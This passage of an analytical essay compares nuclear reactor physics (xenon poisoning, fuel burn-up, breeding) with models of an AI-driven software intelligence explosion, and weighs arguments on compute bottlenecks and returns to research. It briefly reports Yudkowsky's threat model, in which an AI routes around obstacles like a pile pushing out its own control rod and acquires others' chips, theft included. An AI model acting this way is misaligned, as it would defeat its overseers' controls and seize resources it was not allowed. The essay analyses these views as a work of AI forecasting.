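Fission products also limit a reactor's power, but more slowly. About 6% of fissions lead to xenon-135, mostly through the decay of iodine-135 over several hours. Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons thousands of times more readily than uranium-235 does. While a reactor runs, xenon builds up for a day or two until neutrons and radioactive decay destroy it as fast as it forms. After a shutdown, iodine keeps decaying into xenon, but few neutrons remain to destroy the xenon. In a high-power reactor, xenon therefore rises for about ten hours and takes two or three days to clear. A reactor with too little reactivity in reserve cannot restart until then.

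The first large plutonium-producing reactor, at Hanford in Washington state, shut itself down in this way in September 1944. Its power fell to nothing within hours of start-up and recovered the next day. The physicist John Wheeler traced the problem to xenon. The engineers had built more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling them added enough reactivity to overcome the xenon. Xenon also contributed to the Chernobyl accident, because the operators had withdrawn so many control rods partly to compensate for xenon that had built up after an earlier drop in power.

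### Burn-up

Even without xenon, the fuel would eventually run down. The IAEA module estimates that a 250-kilowatt TRIGA running eight hours a day for 200 days a year consumes about 20 grams of uranium-235 annually, around 1% of the amount needed to go critical. Operators compensate by adding one fuel element every two years.

A reactor can exhaust its fuel long before the uranium is gone. An element at the edge of a TRIGA core is worth about 40 cents of reactivity, so burn-up lowers the core's reactivity by about 20 cents a year. If the core starts with $2 of reactivity in reserve and nobody adds fuel, it can run for ten years at most. It would then still hold about 90% of its uranium-235, but k could no longer reach 1.

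Designers can postpone this with a *burnable poison*, an absorber that the neutrons destroy as the fuel is used. The highly enriched TRIGA fuel contains erbium for this purpose. General Atomics calculated that the core gains reactivity over the first half of its life, because the erbium disappears faster than the uranium.

Engineers measure burn-up in power stations as heat produced per tonne of uranium, and fuel is commonly discharged at about 50,000 megawatt-days. Splitting one gram yields a little under one megawatt-day, so about 5% of the atoms have fissioned after four to six years in the core. This is more than three times the share that split in the Hiroshima bomb. The fuel has to come out then partly because neutron-absorbing fission products have built up and partly because radiation and corrosion have aged its metal casing. Higher burn-up would mean less spent fuel and perhaps cheaper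 power. *Full Fuel Cycle Technoeconomic Analysis and Core Design Strategies* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines cores that would run for 24 months between refuellings on uranium enriched beyond today's usual limit of 5%.

### Fuel that a reactor makes for itself

A uranium-238 nucleus that captures a neutron decays within days into plutonium-239, which fissions as readily as uranium-235. Engineers call this *conversion*, and the *conversion ratio* is the number of new fissile atoms (atoms that slow neutrons can split) made for each one consumed. The ratio is about 0.6 in an ordinary water-cooled reactor, so consuming 100 fissile atoms makes 60 new ones, consuming those makes 36, and so on. If the reactor could use every new atom, it would consume 250 in total for the original 100. In practice much of the plutonium leaves with the spent fuel, though plutonium still supplies about a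 third of the energy the fuel releases.

A reactor with a ratio above 1, called a *breeder*, makes more fissile material than it uses. This is hard because each absorbed neutron must yield more than two new ones: one to continue the chain, one to make a replacement atom, and extra to cover losses. A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a slow neutron yields barely more than two. Plutonium yields more when struck by fast neutrons, so most breeder designs use them. An experimental reactor in Idaho demonstrated breeding in 1953.

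Uranium-238 makes up more than 99% of natural uranium, and a breeder reactor can in principle turn most of it into fuel. The fuel supply then depends on a plentiful material instead of a scarce one, but it grows slowly. A breeder typically needs ten years or more to produce enough surplus plutonium to start a second reactor of the same size. Before that reactor can start, people must remove the spent fuel from the breeder, separate the plutonium chemically and make new fuel from it.

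## What would play the part of fuel in AI research

Whether a feedback burst would resemble an ordinary reactor or a breeder depends on what its fuel would be. The best candidate is the stock of improvements that nobody has found yet, because that is what AI research most clearly uses up. Chips and electricity may seem more obvious candidates because both are scarce and expensive, but research does not use chips up, and it draws electricity at a rate that power stations can sustain for decades.

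The people who introduced the chain-reaction comparison to the AI debate rarely had to settle what would play the part of fuel, because they were mostly explaining how a burst might start.

### From Turing to Chicago Pile-1

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) compares an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile, as reactors were then called. The disturbance dies away in a pile below the critical size, but in a large enough pile it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea put to them, and he asked whether a machine could be supercritical. This average number of ideas in reply is close to a definition of k for ideas, although Turing was not thinking of machines that design better machines.

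Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argued in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that an AI's intelligence might leap upwards once it passed a critical threshold. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a blog post from the same year, he illustrated the threshold with the story of the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1.

By 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team had stacked 57 layers of uranium and graphite in a court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. Cadmium control rods kept the reaction from sustaining itself, and the team drew the last one out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. That afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. k was now 1.0006, and the count doubled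 every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times, until he shut the pile down.

Yudkowsky argued that k = 0.9994 and k = 1.0006 are almost equal but have completely different consequences. Someone who predicted the 57th layer's effect from the first 56 would have expected nothing new.

In 2013 Yudkowsky used k for the return that an AI gets from reinvesting its thinking in itself. With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", because each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. For example, if an AI puts 1,000 units of work into itself and gets back only the natural logarithm of that, the return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it. With k slightly above 1 there is "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the world economy and no single system contributes much of the total. An "intelligence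 explosion" needs k well above 1 from the equivalent of prompt neutrons alone, meaning gains that an AI can reinvest quickly, "without the need to build new chip factories first".

In this analogy, better software on existing chips corresponds to prompt neutrons, and new chip factories correspond to delayed neutrons. A feedback burst on fixed compute can rely only on better software.

Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that his comparison between AI and a nuclear chain reaction was not an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He added that a heap of bricks will not try to push a cadmium rod back out, whereas an intelligent agent will look for a way around an obstacle.

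In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, a post for the research project AI Impacts, attributed this jump to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy, with nothing in between, and saw no obvious equivalent in AI. She explained that the nuclear analogy for AI concerns a different change, in which a single pile quickly goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive. The lack of an obvious equivalent matters for the size of a burst as well as its suddenness. Physicists had measured the energy in a uranium nucleus before anyone built a bomb, but nobody has a comparable figure for what remains to be gained from better AI software.

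### What these writers say about stopping

The Chicago pile is a poor example of how a chain reaction ends on its own, because Fermi shut it down when it was producing only about half a watt. By then it had split roughly a billionth of a gram of its 40 or so tonnes of uranium, and neither heat nor shortage of fuel had begun to slow it.

Grace does not discuss how the reaction ends. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the easy gains end but growth continues. By the time the "immediately accessible improvements run out", the AI is clever enough to invent new manufacturing methods and build itself faster processors.

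*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses limits at more length. In it, two imaginary observers who do not understand the bricks argue about whether stacking more of them is safe. Simplicio thinks it must be, because every self-reinforcing process eventually hits a limit. Salviati replies that a bullet's speed also has a limit, and the bullet still pierces skin.

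Salviati is right that a limit need not be low, but it need not be high either. A TRIGA pulse is also a self-reinforcing process with a critical threshold, and it ends harmlessly with the fuel 140 °C warmer. Telling whether a process has a low or high limit requires identifying what it uses up or damages as it grows.

### Uranium does two jobs

In a reactor, the amount and arrangement of the uranium help set k, and fission uses the uranium up. In AI research, different things play these two roles.

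Yudkowsky compares adding computing power to adding uranium bricks. He suggests that an AI design that improves itself only feebly on a small machine might take off on a hundred thousand times as much hardware. Chips therefore have the first of uranium's two roles, affecting whether the loop grows and how fast. Because the loop doesn't use them up, they resemble a catalyst, like the metal in a car's exhaust system that helps the gases react. Adding more metal speeds up the reaction but doesn't change how much gas there is.

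The table applies the same test to the other things that AI research needs.

| Input | Does research use it up? | What a fixed supply limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No, apart from slow wear | Speed |
| Electricity | Yes, but the supply renews itself every second | Speed, through the number of chips that can run |
| Human researchers | No | Speed, while some steps still need people |
| Data | Not physically, but a model gains less from each repeat | Total, for skills that depend on that data |
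| Undiscovered improvements | Yes, since each can be found only once | Total |

### Inputs that set the pace

A chip that has finished one calculation can start another. Chips do fail, but a stock that nobody replaced would shrink only slightly during a burst lasting months. Suppose testing one idea occupies 1% of a company's chips for a week. The company can then test 100 ideas a week, or 5,200 a year. Better researchers would choose better ideas, and tests that used less compute would let the company run more of them, but the number of chips would not bring the search to an end.

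A company can also speed up research by moving its chips from one use to another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the compute that runs AI researchers, the compute that tests ideas and the compute that trains models. It cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs. It also quotes OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth is limited because a share cannot exceed 100%, so an activity that already takes a tenth of the chips can expand at most tenfold this way. From outside, the shift could look like the start of a feedback burst, although part of the gain would come from a reserve that the company can use only once.

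The same is true of a single AI project that acquires other people's chips while the world's total stays fixed. Yudkowsky expected an AI to prefer this to waiting for a new generation of hardware, and he counted theft as one of its options.

The energy a bomb releases drives its fuel apart, whereas a data centre uses electricity and gives off waste heat, which does not make the next software improvement harder to find. A 100-megawatt supply will deliver as much energy next year as this year. It limits how many chips can run at once, so if the chips are already fixed and have enough power, electricity adds no further limit. Cunningham and colleagues name power as a possible constraint on the growth of compute, which is different from a constraint on what existing chips can do. Physics also sets a minimum energy for each bit of information that a conventional computer erases, but that limits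 hardware efficiency.

People also limit the pace as long as AI cannot do every part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of "lack of taste", meaning poor judgement about which ideas deserve an experiment. Suppose an AI system finishes a research step in a minute, but one step in a hundred waits a day for a person's decision. The average step then takes about 15 minutes, and making the AI ten times faster would barely change that. A small share of delayed neutrons governs the pace of a reactor for much the same reason. Unlike fuel, people are not used up, and they can make as many decisions again next year.

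### Data

Data fits neither description neatly. Training on a book does not destroy it, so the next model can learn from it too. But a model that has already learned what it can from a book gains little from training on it again, so it can learn only a limited amount from a fixed collection of text.

Ord lists training data among the possible ceilings. He argues that existing data lacks information about many subjects, especially knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. A system could therefore become very intelligent and still be unable to acquire certain skills. He adds that much recent progress has depended on *verifiable rewards*, meaning training tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off in areas where they do not exist.

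The limit on data is softer than the limit on uranium in a core, for two reasons. First, improved software can learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who argue that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, which would mean that data will not become a bottleneck. Second, AI systems can gather new data by running experiments or working in the world. This data arrives at a limited rate, so for any skill that can be learned this way, data limits the speed of progress but not the total.

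### Improvements that nobody has found

Research uses up discoveries. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky gave this as the reason self-improving AI cannot behave quite like a heap of uranium. A programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so each round needs a new invention. Splitting a uranium nucleus also uses it up, but the remaining nuclei are no harder to split, whereas improvements get harder to find.

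Cunningham and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is between nine and ten doublings of efficiency. The uranium split in a bomb can be given as a share of the total, but that is hard to do for these gains because nobody knows how many doublings are left.

For some parts of AI software, it is easier to judge how much improvement remains. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level programs that do a chip's arithmetic run at 50% of its maximum speed, improving them can at most double their speed. They also consider AI that can improve only some parts of the software. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computation, overall efficiency would only double. They call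 the result a "growth spurt", a period of real acceleration that stalls when the part AI can't improve takes up most of the computation.

One discovery can also open the way to others, as calculus did for physics. This resembles conversion in a reactor, which makes new fuel as it uses up the old. If the conversion ratio were 1 or more, meaning each improvement opened the way to at least one other on average, the supply of improvements would never run out, although the new ones might be harder to find. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI research.

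Yudkowsky recognises that each gain can be made only once, since "you cannot invent the steam engine twice", but he sees no reason to expect the gains to stop at any particular point. This is a fair answer to someone who claims to know that they will soon run out, but it gives no reason to think they will continue for long.

People can also be wrong about what counts as fuel. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that released three times the expected energy. The bomb's designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it was inert. A survey today of possible AI improvements could leave out something equally large.

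### A limit on speed and a limit on the total

A simple calculation shows the difference between chips and undiscovered improvements. Suppose two companies each have enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, and neither can get more chips. At the first company, halving the computation each copy needs takes six months, and every later halving takes twice as long as the one before, because the problem gets harder faster than the workforce grows. The second company halves the computation every six months until each copy needs one-sixteenth of the original amount, the minimum possible with any software.

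| Years | Copies at the first company | Copies at the second company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1.5 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 3.5 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| 7.5 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 31.5 | 640,000 | 160,000 |
| 511.5 | 10,240,000 | 160,000 |

The second company stops growing at 160,000 copies because its software has a ceiling. The first has the same number of chips but no software ceiling, so it never stops growing, although each doubling takes longer than the last. A fixed stock of chips therefore sets a final level only if there is also a limit on what each unit of compute can do. The final level is the product of the two, so with four times the chips, the second company would stop at 640,000 copies.

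Economic models of AI progress often contain no such limit. In the usual formula for progress under fixed compute, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, but improvements never run out. Cunningham and colleagues use growth "fizzling out" to mean that the growth rate falls, as it does at the first company.

Someone planning for the next ten years could reasonably object that this hardly matters, because after seven and a half years the two companies are in the same position, and the first will need another eight years to double its workforce. Ord's table of growth patterns includes a much slower case, which never stops but in which each doubling multiplies the time elapsed by a number with 302 digits. For practical purposes such a process has ended, like the chain reaction in a reactor core that can no longer go critical.

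The objection holds as long as the chips stay fixed. Suppose the two companies had four times as many chips from the beginning and, generously, that research sped up in proportion. After seven and a half years, the first company's software would be about 61 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 16 times. The second company's would still be 16 times as efficient, and the extra chips would only let it run more copies. A similar difference would appear if new chips arrived after a burst had nearly stopped. Software research would speed up again at the first company but not at the second.

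## The view that fixed compute would stop a feedback burst early

If a company cannot get more chips, it can test only so many ideas a week, however many AI researchers it has. People who expect a feedback burst to end early think this would hold progress back soon after AI took over the research. They think the search for improvements would stop speeding up after a modest gain and then slow down. They mostly do not claim that software has little room to improve.

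### Ideas waiting for chips

AI research is largely experimental, because researchers often cannot tell whether a change will improve a model until they train a model with it. Suppose researchers at the company from the previous section produce 100 ideas a week, exactly as many as its chips can test. If AI increases the research labour tenfold, 900 of each week's 1,000 ideas have to wait.

The extra labour still helps, because the company can now test the best 100 ideas out of 1,000. But each further tenfold increase in labour adds less. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve and the AI systems rank them perfectly, the best 100 of 1,000 ideas are on average 1.75 standard deviations better than a typical idea. The best 100 of 10,000 are 2.67 better, and the best 100 of 100,000 are 3.37 better. Selection would help more if a few ideas were worth far more than the rest, and less if the ranking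 were poor.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They accept that a burst would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. But they think research also needs data from experiments, and that neither input can fully replace the other. A burst could then last only until compute for experiments ran short, and continuing it would require more chips. AI could speed up chip production too, but only once it had spread through the chip industry and probably much of the economy that supplies it.

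Their evidence is indirect. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, with each growing about three- to fourfold a year. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, added in a joint interview with Erdil on the Dwarkesh Podcast that traditional software improves by about 30% a year, roughly as fast as hardware. He also said that new algorithms tend to come from laboratories with many chips. Several of the most important, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), were ways of using more hardware or using it better.

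The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that two things growing together showed that one caused the other. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that staff at leading AI companies were also growing two- or threefold a year, so the history does not separate the effect of chips from that of people.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated parts of research without setting off an explosion. They concede that this is not direct evidence about how far labour can replace experiments.

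### A maximum speed

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard formula to AI research. Let L be labour and K be compute for experiments, both as multiples of today's amounts. If the two have equal weight, research input is

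F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Today K, L and F all equal 1, and doubling both K and L doubles F. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If compute stays at 1, all that remains in the bracket is the ½ from compute, and F can never exceed

maximum speed = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to F = 2L/(L + 1). Ten times the labour makes research 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can more than double its speed. At σ = 5/6 (about 0.83), the limit on the speedup is 32 times. Erdil and Barnett use σ = 0.7, an estimate of how easily labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing, which gives a limit of about 5 times.

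| Labour, as a multiple of today's | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 | 32 | No limit |

These limits depend heavily on giving the inputs equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, each input's importance at the margin equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If compute had a weight of two thirds on that basis, the limit at σ = 0.83 would fall from 32 to under 8, and the limit at σ = 0.5 would fall from 2 to 1.5. If compute instead had a weight of one third, the limit at σ = 0.83 would rise to 243.

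### Less than an order of magnitude

Erdil and Barnett say that an elasticity of 0.7 would end a burst after efficiency improves by "less than an order of magnitude", but they do not show the calculation. Tom Davidson, who thinks a burst could go much further, tried to reconstruct it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He interpreted it as based on the maximum speed, which he puts at about 6 after rounding ρ to −0.4. But a limit on speed does not limit the total improvement, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

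Asking when the burst would stop accelerating does give a figure of the right size. The answer depends on the *returns to software research*, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If research labour grew in step with software efficiency, and research needed only labour, progress would accelerate whenever r was above 1.

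With two equally weighted inputs, 1% more labour at first adds only 0.5% to research input, so r must be above 2 for progress to accelerate. At σ = 0.7, once labour has grown fivefold, 1% more labour adds only a third of a percent, and r must be above 3. A burst with r equal to 3 would therefore accelerate until software was about five times as efficient as at the start, and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues use an r of about 1 in their rough calibration, and with equal weights the burst would never begin at that value.

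Whitfill and Wu show more generally that if σ is below 1, explosive growth requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find. They consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. Their estimates of σ were about 2.6 under one set of assumptions and about zero under another.

### Slowing for ever without a ceiling

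Once extra labour has stopped helping, research input is constant, so cumulative research effort simply grows in proportion to time. By the definition of r, software efficiency then doubles r times whenever the cumulative effort doubles. If A is efficiency as a multiple of its starting level and t is the time since the start,

A = (1 + t/T)^r

T is how long it would take, at the new constant pace, to repeat all the research done before the start. The same result comes from Whitfill and Wu's equation for software progress if research input is constant and doubling it would double the pace:

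dA/dt = (r/T) × A^(1 − 1/r)

The growth rate is r/(T + t), which falls towards zero but never reaches it. Efficiency grows as a power of time and eventually passes any given level, unless software has a ceiling for some other reason. The first of the two imaginary companies in the previous section, where each doubling took twice as long as the last, followed this formula with r = 1.

Suppose r is 1 and software efficiency is tripling every year when AI labour suddenly becomes unlimited. If σ is 0.7, research immediately goes five times as fast. The first doubling of efficiency takes about 66 days, the second 133 and the third 266. The table shows how long larger gains would take with three different maximum speeds.

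| Gain in software efficiency | Maximum speed 2 | Maximum speed 5 | Maximum speed 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.1 years | 20 months | 3 months |
| 100 times | 45 years | 18 years | 2.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 455 years | 182 years | 28 years |

With a maximum speed of 5, the burst raises efficiency tenfold in under two years, but the next tenfold gain takes about 16 more years and the one after that about 164. If efficiency had kept tripling every year, it would have grown tenfold in 25 months and a hundredfold in a little over four years. The burst stays ahead of the old trend for only about two years, because the old trend depended on growing numbers of people and chips.

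The result also depends heavily on r. With r = 2 and the same maximum speed of 5, efficiency grows tenfold in nine months, a hundredfold in just over three years and a thousandfold in eleven years.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without a formula. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he agrees that AI models have begun to improve themselves and expects rapid progress for a year or more. But he thinks friction will offset a growing share of the gains, and that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

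One source of friction is that AI systems are good at improving a single measured number, such as a model's error on a test, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of models, but it never changed his job.

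Another reason is that ten thousand copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from running three or four AI agents, but that few people can use 30 or 40 well and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. Executives also decide who gets the chips, and he doubts they would give billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI systems working alone.

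Lambert illustrates the point about agents with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that limits how much a job can speed up when part of it cannot go any faster. If the fixed part takes a tenth of the time, the job can never go more than ten times as fast. This is the constant-elasticity formula with σ = 0.5 and a weight of one tenth on the fixed part, so Lambert is using a version of the same model as Erdil and Barnett. They disagree mainly about what the fixed part contains. For Erdil and Barnett, it is experiments. Lambert also includes human judgement and company politics, which better AI or a change of management might remove.

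An experiment by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives Lambert some support. It had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour kept yielding improvements for longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The curve of the agents' progress comes from a single run, and later models may do better.

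### Ways round the bottleneck

Davidson replies that AI researchers would have many ways to learn more from the same chips. They could test ideas on smaller models, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. They could also make every layer of the software more efficient and come up with better ideas. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so he expects estimates from manufacturing to overstate the bottleneck. He adds that one route to better AI that doesn't need much compute would be enough, since researchers would switch to whichever route worked.

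He also doubts that the formula applies to such an extreme case. Economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas a burst could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. The data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

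Estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher σ. The economist Chad Jones suggests this is because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. As an extreme case, he says that unlimited AI researchers could do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, so labour can in principle replace compute completely. The example does little to support his case if the number of chips is fixed, because AI researchers also run on chips and would use far more computation imagining the network than running it directly.

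Davidson's strongest numerical argument is about the maximum speed. If σ were 0.7, even an unlimited supply of the best possible researchers would make AI progress only five or six times as fast. He finds any limit below 10 implausible and doubts limits below 30, so he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, he says, the bottleneck would make little difference until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. Judging by the first table, the difference appears a little sooner, since a thousand times today's labour makes research 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83 and 32 times as fast at σ = 1.

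### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, so neither research input stays fixed, and the burst accelerates whenever r is above 1.

The usual answer is that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models. Whitfill and Wu show why better algorithms do not increase the number of these experiments a company can run. Suppose a company has 200 units of research compute and its largest training run uses 100, so it can run two full-size experiments. If its software becomes twice as efficient, its research compute is worth 400 of the old units, but the same training run is now worth 200, so the company can still run only two.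 The number of experiments it can run at a hundredth of full size likewise stays at 200.

Research on how algorithms behave at different sizes supports this view. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes his team's work at the University of Chicago and says, roughly, that the improvements that help large models most take the most compute to find and confirm. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. In their extreme example, an algorithm helps only to the extent that there is enough training compute to exploit it, so with compute fixed, even a huge number of excellent new algorithms would bring no further gain.

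Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. An AI system with no prospect of getting more chips would look for algorithms that suited the chips it had, as university researchers with small budgets already do.

Davidson objects that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, but it has not. This is a good argument that near-frontier experiments are not the only thing that matters. It is a weaker argument against the formula, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and may have partly made up for the lost experiments.

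On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave Erdil and Besiroglu more direct evidence from a survey in which AI researchers guessed that they would still make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their compute. Erdil replied that this applies to one researcher losing compute, not to the whole field losing it, because a researcher with few chips can still use discoveries that others made with many. Nobody has seen the whole industry lose most of its compute. Besiroglu said that some companies run several training teams with different numbers of people and chips, but that, as far as he knew, they had published nothing about the results.

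Neither side claims to be sure. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of σ for AI research and call their evidence low-quality. When Patel asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if human-level AI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu answered "quite high", reasoning that AI could arrive that early only through a great deal of software progress. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

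## The view that a burst would run far on fixed compute

Besides doubting the compute bottleneck, Davidson thinks AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could improve software fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. He thinks the gains could reach several orders of magnitude before progress fell back to its old pace. He and his co-authors made this argument in two papers, the first on whether progress would accelerate and the second on how far it would go.

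### When progress speeds up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from the moment when AI can do every task in AI research. They imagine chips that can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computation a researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

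In Eth and Davidson's first example, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress keeps slowing, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle". In their second example, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, so infinitely many would fit into eight months.

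The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two, which means that r, the returns to software research, is above 1. The fizzle has an r of about 0.63 and the explosion an r of about 1.7. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in ten months. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to the recent yearly improvement of leading AI systems from software, chips and spending combined. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall before then, because a fixed amount of hardware limits how much software can improve.

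### Evidence that r is above 1

Researchers can estimate r today, while people still do most of the research, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, where the computing needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Its best estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates elsewhere were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

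Eth and Davidson also make a cruder comparison for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems has improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers has grown by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They advise readers not to rely on that figure.

They then adjust for what these studies leave out. Epoch AI measured training efficiency, but not better ways of using a trained model or new abilities. Each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two, which takes their guess to between 1 and 4. But all the evidence comes from years when compute was growing, and the extra chips may account for some of the progress, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

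On a ratio scale, 1 is the midpoint of the range 0.5 to 2. The evidence shows that an accelerating burst is possible, but there is little evidence that it is more likely than a fizzle. Eth and Davidson call such a burst "at least decently likely".

### A model with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden calculated the size of the burst in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research group where Davidson works. Their model starts from a formula that economists use for technological progress. Let S be the level of software, L the labour of AI researchers and C the compute for experiments. Leaving out constants that only set the units,

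dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β), where R = L^α × C^(1−α)

R is the combined research input. The number λ is below 1 because researchers working side by side duplicate work. A larger β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster as software gets better. The number α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. The formula for R assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between the two, so extra labour always helps.

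Compute stays fixed, and labour grows in step with software because AI does all the research. Replacing L with S shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(β − λα). With p for λα and r for λα/β, the rule is

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much an immediate doubling of labour speeds up research. If p were 1, this would be Eth and Davidson's rule. A smaller p makes any acceleration or slowdown gentler. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last if p is 1, and 9% longer if p is 0.3.

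With r fixed above 1, the rule again leads to infinite software in a finite time, so Forethought adds a ceiling. If the ceiling starts D doublings away, r falls by 1/D of its starting value with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

The model counts software as doubling when an improvement helps research as much as twice as many copies of the same AI would, so making the AI a cleverer researcher can count as several doublings. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and accounts for half of AI progress, with compute accounting for the other half. One year of recent AI progress is then worth eight doublings, four from software and the equivalent of four from compute. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so eight doublings also correspond to about one order of magnitude of effective compute.

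### Four inputs

The model needs four numbers, and the authors give each a range.

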